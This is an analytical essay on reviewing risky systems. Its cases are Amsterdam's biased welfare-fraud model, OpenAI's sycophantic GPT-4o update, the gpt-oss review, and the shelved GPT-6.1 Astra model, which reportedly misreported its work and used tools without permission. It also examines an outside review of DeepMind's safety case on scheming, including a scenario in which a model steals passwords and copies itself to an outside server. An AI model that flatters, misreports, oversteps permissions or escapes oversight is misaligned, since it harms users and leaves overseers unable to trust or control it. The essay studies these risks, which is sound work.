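| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Model, first version | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

It is unclear whether the city compared the model with its caseworkers on the same applications. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make that comparison. The accounts may differ because, according to the register entry, an employee checked the applications that the model flagged. That check would reveal wrongful flags, but not whether caseworkers would have flagged applications more accurately. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that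 the model was no better than caseworkers rests on a comparison with their earlier results.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, though De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later said that he would have struggled to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure.

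### Why the results changed

The training data can explain the increase in flags. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained mainly on suspicious cases will tend to overestimate how common they are.

In the test, the first version caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and wrongly flagged about 26% of the rest. If only 70 of 1,000 live applicants deserved investigation, a model with those error rates would flag 31 of them and about 240 of the other applicants. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test. The true share of deserving cases is unknown, and the reweighted model had different error rates, but the share of wrong flags would still be higher than in the test.

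Lighthouse points out that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. But the model would then have missed more of the cases the city wanted to find, and the new bias, which is harder to explain, might have remained.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. It made the model give warning signs more weight for Western applicants and less for non-Western ones. The adjustment that balanced the two groups in 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic, could have been too large for the people who applied in the summer of 2023. This would explain the reversal on nationality better than the one on gender, since the city had not reweighted for gender.

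Staff judgements could also have contributed. The live model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers. This may be a coincidence, or applications from women and Dutch citizens may more often have looked suspicious without containing serious errors, or employees may have applied the label differently in the pilot than the experts had in the test.

Some of the change may have been due to chance. In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but Lighthouse gives no margin of error. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17% of the women. If the model treated both groups identically, a gap at least that large would still appear about 9% of the time. With more wrongful flags in each group, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

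The shift is harder to interpret because the original test results are in doubt. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. The overall conclusions were the same, but the original results are less certain than the city's confidence suggested.

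No one has established which explanation is right. The city's plan depended on the assumption that a model that was fair and accurate on old applications would remain so on new ones, and the pilot gave good reason to reject that assumption. The city could have learned more, at less risk to applicants, by running the model silently on new applications while caseworkers continued to make the referrals. Investigators would also have needed to examine a random sample of applications that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged, to find out what both were missing.

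### Whether the safeguards worked

On a favourable reading, the city did what a careful developer should. It tested the model and its caseworkers for bias by the same standard, limited the live trial and stopped when the results were bad. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare by the end of 2024, and a city less willing to look for problems could have used a faulty model on applicants for years. Amsterdam also gave journalists enough access to find a bias that the city had missed.

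The cost was modest for government IT. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus the Deloitte contract. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered the cost in under three months.

However, the decision to stop was less automatic than this suggests. The team knew that uncorrected bias would end the project, and it monitored fairness and effectiveness. But neither the joint investigation nor the register entry gives a level of bias or error at which the pilot had to end. The people running the pilot wanted to continue, and a politician overruled them partly because the result would be hard to defend. With a less sympathetic official or less public attention after the childcare scandal, the same results might have led to another year of testing on real applicants.

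The alternative reading is that the Participation Council had found the main problem more than a year before the pilot but lacked the standing to stop it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the group had opposed the pilot.

The pilot only partly vindicates the council. The council had warned of discrimination in general, and nothing in the published accounts suggests it expected bias against women and Dutch citizens. It also opposed the experiment on principle, so a successful pilot would probably not have changed its mind. This makes its prediction less impressive, because a reviewer who would reject every version of a system will be right about any version that fails.

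The proportionality argument deserves more credit because the city could have examined it in 2022 without scoring anyone. As with the sepsis alarm, most flags will be wrong if real cases are rare. The council's 3% counted only fraud, while Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the two sides would have had to agree on a figure. Calculating the expected number of wrongful flags from that figure would have taken an afternoon and might have exposed the threshold problem before the pilot.

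Both readings can be true. The pilot limited the harm from a bad assumption, and the council had given the city a reason to check that assumption earlier. The council could get a variable removed but could not delay the pilot. An official decided to stop the pilot in response to its results and to other politicians.

Giving the council a veto would have been hard to justify, because it represents some of the people with an interest in welfare policy but not taxpayers or every applicant. A more reasonable rule would have required the city to answer the March 2022 letter publicly and put the disagreement to elected members before any live trial. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* already promises that the city will explain its choices "honestly and clearly". The guidelines also credit the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check and say that the city eventually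 discontinued the algorithm, but omit that the council had asked the city to do so. Goelzer used similar words in *Slimme Check* (2024), eight months after the pilot ended.

The public Algorithm Register has a similar gap, because its entry on Smart Check doesn't mention the pilot's results or the objections. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as better than staff and more equal in its treatment of most groups. Canada, by contrast, requires its federal government to publish peer reviews of some automated systems.

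### What not deploying left in place

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, the work went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called stopping it "a bit like no decision", because many of de Zwart's objections also apply to people. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than human staff.

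One reason to hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers is that it applies the same mistake to every application. Another is that an applicant may find it harder to argue with a score than with a person. But these reasons do not make the caseworkers fair. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and said her group had always maintained this. The council wanted the model rejected, but it also wanted benefits that keep up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less suspicion from officials. IJmker suggested that the city could have spent the money on staff to contact people in person.

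The pilot showed that the model was not worth deploying in its current form. It did not show that these alternatives would have worked better, because nobody has tested them against Smart Check. Bodaar said the city would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

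Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had repeatedly postponed it by the time the joint investigation was published in June 2025. The city can already measure this bias with the test it developed for Smart Check, which also works on caseworkers' referrals. If it ran the test every year, it could see whether its caseworkers are becoming fairer and would have a better baseline for judging any future proposal to replace them.

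## Two OpenAI releases in 2025

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a live pilot went badly. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched an update that had done well in user trials, although some of its own testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days. In August, after asking outsiders to criticise part of its safety testing, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that it could not withdraw afterwards.

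### Expert doubts about GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April OpenAI began rolling out an update that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

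OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more responses like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

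Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety tests. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which it relies on to catch what the other tests miss.

Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong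 call".

The A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because they partly measured what OpenAI had just trained the model to do. The company had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups, among other things, to decide whether the model had improved. Both steps depended on people approving of the responses that serve them best. When someone wants encouragement for a rash decision, they don't, and a worse model gets better results. A reviewer could have noticed the overlap by comparing the lists of training scores and launch metrics, without talking to the model.

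Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose 98 of every 100 conversations are routine and the update raises approval in them from 80% to 82%. In the other two, someone in distress asks for advice, and approval falls from 80% to 40%. Overall approval still rises to about 81%. In practice, some of the distressed users may have liked the sycophantic responses, in which case even a separate approval figure for those conversations would have looked fine.

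OpenAI says that people had also started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Staff tested answers on subjects such as suicide, but the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A model that harms well-meaning users by agreeing too readily could pass most of those tests.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

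### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That is fair, but a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is hard to act on. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, a rule to stop whenever a tester felt uneasy would block most of them.

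OpenAI had options between launching and withholding the update. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written similar prompts, and had other people compare the old and new versions. This might have tested the testers' concerns within days. In the management experiments where devil's advocacy improved plans, the planners had to respond to each objection. OpenAI does not describe having such a requirement in April 2025.

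After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users could comment before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the rolled-back update in advance because it expected little to change.

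OpenAI's promise about blocking launches matters most because it offers testers standing, which US bank regulators still list in SR 26-2 as a condition of effective challenge. But OpenAI did not say who would decide or how serious a doubt had to be to stop a launch. Unless it settles both, the people who preferred the user data in April could make the same choice next time on the same evidence.

### Estimating the worst case for gpt-oss

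OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. On 5 August 2025, it published the *weights* of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who downloads them can keep and modify the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after such a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the launch that summer for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

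OpenAI had trained both models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. The company therefore tried to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could achieve. It made private versions of the larger model that did not refuse, gave them further training in biology or cybersecurity, and tested whether they reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on risks of severe harm. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they did not.

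OpenAI also asked whether the release would give the public more dangerous biological capabilities than existing open models already did. On most tests, at least one of those models came close to the specially trained gpt-oss without any special training. Attackers could modify those models too, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; the biosecurity organisation SecureBio; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of its training data, and results from a trial on another model, o4-mini. They also questioned the researchers in a one-hour session.

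### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. According to METR, OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17. In its summary, METR counts eight as implemented and one of the urgent six as only partly addressed. OpenAI lists that one as implemented, which probably explains the difference.

The table shows some of the recommendations from all three reviewers. OpenAI does not say who made the three that it rejected.

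| Recommendation | OpenAI's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Check that scores on ProtocolQA, a biology test, are reliable | Fixed faults, reran the models and added a similar new test | Adopted |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported refusals separately, before and after the extra training | Adopted |
| Show how scores change with more attempts or computing | Reported adding plots for biology and cybersecurity; METR found them for one test in the paper | Adopted |
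| State what counts as High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed, according to METR |
| Use the best of several attempts in every test | Had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from full reruns | Rejected |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High | Considered its safety information unique; wider changes were out of scope | Rejected |
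| Estimate what an open model could add where closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little | Rejected |

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore considered ProtocolQA especially important to whether OpenAI would class a model as High. If the test had made models look weaker than they were, OpenAI might have reached the wrong conclusion.

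The faults had made models look stronger than they were. OpenAI corrected them and also built a test from 52 procedures that were not available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. Every model scored below the threshold on that test as well. The challenge was useful even though it did not change the conclusion, because the reviewers identified an important result and OpenAI checked it in a second way.

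The advice on refusals was also sound. A model that refuses to answer and one that doesn't know the answer both score zero, but an attacker can make the first one dangerous by training it not to refuse.

Reviewers asked OpenAI to use the best of several attempts because an attacker can keep trying. A model that solves a hacking exercise on 10% of its attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, if the attempts are independent. In cybersecurity, OpenAI already allowed for 12 attempts in its main score and tested a version of the reviewers' idea. In biology, an attacker may not be able to tell which answer is best without doing an experiment, so the gain from repeated attempts could well be small, as OpenAI expected. But OpenAI published no estimate of that gain, even though reviewers had called the request urgent.

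OpenAI's reason for keeping ProtocolQA is harder to judge. If the test detects something that the others miss, dropping it would indeed leave a gap. But it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Keeping the test may have made it easier to classify models as below High, depending on how OpenAI combines the results.

The published totals seem inconsistent. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, of which it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other two reviewers made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some items.

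OpenAI also rejected 11 recommendations but published reasons for only the three urgent ones. METR reports that OpenAI gave it reasons for not adopting some of its suggestions, but most of those reasons are not public. A two-page numbered list of each recommendation, its author, its urgency and OpenAI's response would have let readers check the totals.

### The unpublished thresholds

The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed concerned the definition of High. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, how an attack might happen, available safeguards and other factors.

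METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. This time OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had pre-registered them.

The two replies are compatible, since OpenAI can combine test results with broader judgement under its Preparedness Framework. But nobody outside OpenAI can check either part. For example, in a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Whether the models passed depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI used the 80th percentile as its indicative threshold for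 the new test of unpublished procedures, so a reader might reasonably expect the same threshold here.

Publishing fixed thresholds is difficult in practice because developers keep replacing old tests with new ones. METR accepts this and suggests, as a compromise, that a developer could update its thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. OpenAI could have shared its thresholds with METR in August 2025 without publishing anything, because METR had already signed a confidentiality agreement.

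### What the reviewers could not question

OpenAI told the reviewers it would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and proposed either additional tests or better ways of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions for reducing the risk, but OpenAI did not use the one METR made.

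A time limit is useful because without one, reviewers could ask for years of research and a developer could ignore all their requests as impractical. But 14 business days is too short for most new studies with human participants, such as a trial of whether the model helps beginners in a laboratory. OpenAI had already moved the launch date that summer and could not have reversed a wrong decision, so it had good reason to allow more time for at least the most important requests.

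METR also did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review did not cover several key assumptions, including that a model below High is safe enough to publish. METR could ask OpenAI to explain its criteria clearly, but OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether they were valid.

Another was the limit on attackers' resources. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with strong infrastructure and a large computing budget. That is a demanding standard, but METR notes that the review did not cover attackers with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on. Computing also tends to get cheaper, and people can keep the weights indefinitely, so an attack that was too expensive in 2025 may later become affordable.

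The comparison with other open models also depends on the assumption that a release is acceptable if it adds little to what is already available. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer accepts it, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and then serve as the baseline for the next. This objection would have been outside the reviewers' scope, as would a counter-proposal such as publishing only the smaller model.

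OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says that this did not alter its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The reference had appeared in the discussion of the thresholds, the subject on which METR was most critical. METR disclosed the deletion, so readers at least know that something was removed and where.

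### OpenAI's case for a methodology review

OpenAI defends its choice of a methodology review over independent tests in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). Estimating the worst case meant training a large model at a scale that few organisations outside the major AI companies can manage. OpenAI argues that outsiders repeating the work would probably not have learned much about the worst case, and that looking for gaps in its methods and evidence was more productive.

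This is a good argument against having outsiders repeat the training, since a weaker attempt might have produced a less dangerous model and given false reassurance. But outsiders could still have tested the versions that OpenAI had already trained, as SecureBio did for biology. According to the model card, SecureBio found that a specially trained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model, but was less reliable than o3. METR could have done similar tests in cybersecurity. A methodology review can expose a bad test, and independent testing can add to that by revealing abilities that the developer never thought to look for.

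OpenAI's terms also affect how much weight the public should give to such reviews. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Excerpts from its contracts show that assessors must get written approval before publishing and that their work is confidential. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer can legitimately use this power to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but could also use it to delay or weaken criticism. A safer arrangement would let the developer remove specified kinds of secrets and give the assessor the final decision on everything else. OpenAI has since tried giving assessors closer access, by embedding them in November 2026.

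### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's own staff had a much larger effect on a launch. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The Associated Press described the decision as a delay. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help.

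Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. She told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In April 2025 OpenAI had put favourable user data ahead of the GPT-4o testers' doubts, but in 2026 it put its safety staff's findings ahead of a more capable product that was only weeks from launch. US bank regulators once suggested looking for past changes as evidence that reviewers have influence, and by that standard OpenAI's safety staff had influence. OpenAI had also changed its procedures. For GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, it had introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that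 a model had to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before staff could use it.

Even so, this only partly tested the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, which was to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the metrics looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on measured tests, and poor results are easier to defend as a reason to block a launch than a feeling that something is off.

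OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Thomas Beaumont of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Launching a model known to overstep its permissions would have been embarrassing that week, and safety staff might find it harder to stop a similar model when the company is under less pressure.

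Outside academics mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the news great but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make these choices. OpenAI did not say publicly how large the regressions were, what standard the model missed, or whether Jain could have blocked the launch if Altman had disagreed.

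Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI told the Journal that it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. Reviewers of those models will need tests that OpenAI has not used in training. Otherwise, they could repeat the mistake of April 2025, when the company judged an update partly by the same approval it had trained the model to win.

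## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The reviewers of gpt-oss criticised OpenAI's tests but did not judge whether the models should be released. In 2026 another group of outsiders examined a full safety case, including the reasoning that connects test results to a conclusion. Google DeepMind had published the safety case in May 2025 to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The model had been available for more than a year when the review appeared, so the exercise was a trial of a reviewing method rather than a pre-launch review.

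### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from industries in which failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and tall buildings.

A modern safety case is structured as a tree. The top of the tree is a *claim*, such as "this sepsis alarm is safe to use on this ward". The smaller claims below it would together make it true: the software detects most patients with sepsis, nurses answer the alarms, and ordinary rounds find the patients the software misses. An *argument* explains why the smaller claims are enough. *Evidence*, such as trial results or staffing records, supports the claims at the bottom. This structure lets a reviewer point to the exact step that seems doubtful.

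The review used a version of this method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) designed partly to counter confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. They ask these writers to search for defeaters, record them, and either resolve each one or consciously accept the remaining doubt. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak, such as the hospital having tested the alarm only on a quiet weekend. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log full of unanswered alarms.

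Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

*(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))*

Suppose the claim is that a model lacks some ability, and the evidence is that it failed a test. If 95% of models without the ability fail and 50% of models with it fail, the measure is 0.45/1.45, or 0.31. If the test is so hard that 90% of models with the ability fail too, the measure drops to 0.03, and failing is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

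Small doubts also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The paper recommends that developers bring in outsiders to find flaws, and Stephen Barrett later led the review of DeepMind's case.

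### DeepMind's argument

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause harm, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. DeepMind made the first argument, which avoids having to prove that a model has good intentions, a difficult task. DeepMind was concerned about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model might sabotage code, research or the decisions of people who ask it for advice.

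The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. DeepMind will oversee an AI model at least as well as it oversees employees, so a scheming model would need "top human-level" stealth.
3. The model would also need basic *situational awareness*, meaning that it could discover and use relevant facts about where and how it is running.
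4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both abilities, and the tests reflect what scheming would require.
5. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had the wrong aims.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of the five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking rules, but it is penalised if an occasional check finds a violation. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish the task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

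If scheming requires both abilities, DeepMind needs to show only that one is missing. To use invented figures, if it is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 80% confident that it lacks awareness, it can be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one. The reviewers objected that either ability might be enough. A model with no awareness could find the facts it needs in its instructions, and a model with no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind would have to show that both abilities are missing, and its confidence in this example would fall from 96% to 64%.

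DeepMind's conclusion rested partly on outside tests. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, outside testers also thought the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed.

### Who reviewed it, and at what cost

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of six who each worked about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Robin Bloomfield had co-designed Assurance 2.0, so the team was not a neutral judge of how well the method works.

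The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), and DeepMind published the safety case in May, though it may have run the tests before the launch. Google cited the safety case in its later summary of the model's safety, but the September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's policy on severe risks, described its danger levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The reviewers therefore applied the standard they would expect of a case that supports a launch, which is stricter than the one a research paper would normally face.

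To avoid groupthink, each member of the team first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, much as people do at the start of a premortem. For the same reason, the team recommends that reviewers form their own view of what could go wrong before reading the developer's.

At the end, the team compared these early notes with its final findings. The pooled notes already contained many of the criticisms, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them. A few good points in the notes were missing from the findings, such as one member's observation that DeepMind considered whether the model could scheme but not how likely it was to try. A few experts reading alone for several days might therefore find many of the same problems for much less money, although they would have less evidence to support them.

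Four person-months is a small amount of work for a large AI company. Anthropic's first comparable report took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Calendar time is a bigger obstacle. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, so a three-month review would use up most of that period. Six people working full time could do the same amount of work in about three weeks. The review team also spent effort reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published. With closer contact, the team could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

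### From the claim to the risk pathways

The reviewers began with the top-level claim, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This claim is broader than DeepMind's argument, which mostly concerned scheming. The claim would also cover a badly trained model that caused a disaster openly or by mistake. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm in those situations too.

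DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the paper. Elsewhere it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to continue, so they chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

Next, the reviewers drew a model of the system with eleven components, including the language model, the software that assembles its instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors, and the people who can intervene. DeepMind had mainly tested the language model, but a model that cannot work out its situation in a short test might learn it over weeks from internal documents and saved notes.

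The operating environment was also unclear. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The same model could do far more damage if deployed across all of Google, so this gap alone would justify sending the case back.

The reviewers then asked how long the case would stay valid. Stealth draws on planning, creativity and an understanding of what others know, all of which make a model more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to improve the same abilities that its safety case relied on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what test result or change in the system would invalidate the argument.

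They also worked out their own *risk pathways*, the sequences of events by which the model could cause severe harm. They developed four:

- A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a more capable successor exploits the weakness.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they oversee.
- A misaligned model causes harm directly.
- An employee makes a mistake that gives a model dangerous access.

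In one scenario of the last kind, a researcher tests a model in a supposedly isolated environment but leaves it with a powerful account and an open internet connection. The model copies passwords to an outside server and sets itself up there. The model needs hacking and planning skills to do this, but the reviewers rated stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not essential. A model that failed all of DeepMind's tests might still be able to do it.

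Drawing up pathways independently was useful because it revealed some that DeepMind's premises did not cover. But employee error and over-reliance do not require scheming, so they count against the broad top claim more than against the narrower argument about scheming. The reviewers also relied on their own judgement to rate how plausible each pathway was.

The team then went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Most of the new ones concerned the scope of the claim, the research DeepMind cited, and how the surrounding system could make up for abilities the model lacked.

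### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind's argument about stealth depends on the premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. If an average employee could cause such harm despite that oversight, a model would not need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do the same, and its failure on stealth tests would be less reassuring. DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence for the premise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind states that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

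The reviewers offered two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither disaster required anyone to hide anything, because someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed.

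The Knight Capital failure does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, since the company lost less than half a billion dollars and nobody died. The CrowdStrike outage meets it, but DeepMind could reply that a temporary outage did not "significantly harm humanity". The dispute is partly about how to define severe harm, and DeepMind should have supplied that definition.

DeepMind could also reply that these were accidents, while its premise is about people who intend harm. But in the diagram of its argument, the premise is that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample if a $2 billion loss is severe. A more charitable version is that people who *want* to cause severe harm cannot do so under default oversight without exceptional stealth. An accident cannot refute this version, because nobody was trying to get a harmful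 change past the checks.

Accidents are still evidence against the charitable version. The outage showed that a single accepted update could do billions of dollars of damage. An engineer who wanted that result could have submitted the same update and hidden only the motive. A saboteur can also search for gaps in the checks, which accidents get through only by chance. But companies send out vast numbers of updates and very few cause disasters, so the saboteur would have to know which faults the checks would miss. That takes technical skill and knowledge of the system, but not necessarily much stealth.

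Employees rarely sabotage their companies on this scale, but this is weak evidence that oversight stops them. Most do not want to, and those who do may be afraid of prison. A misaligned model might have neither reason to hold back.

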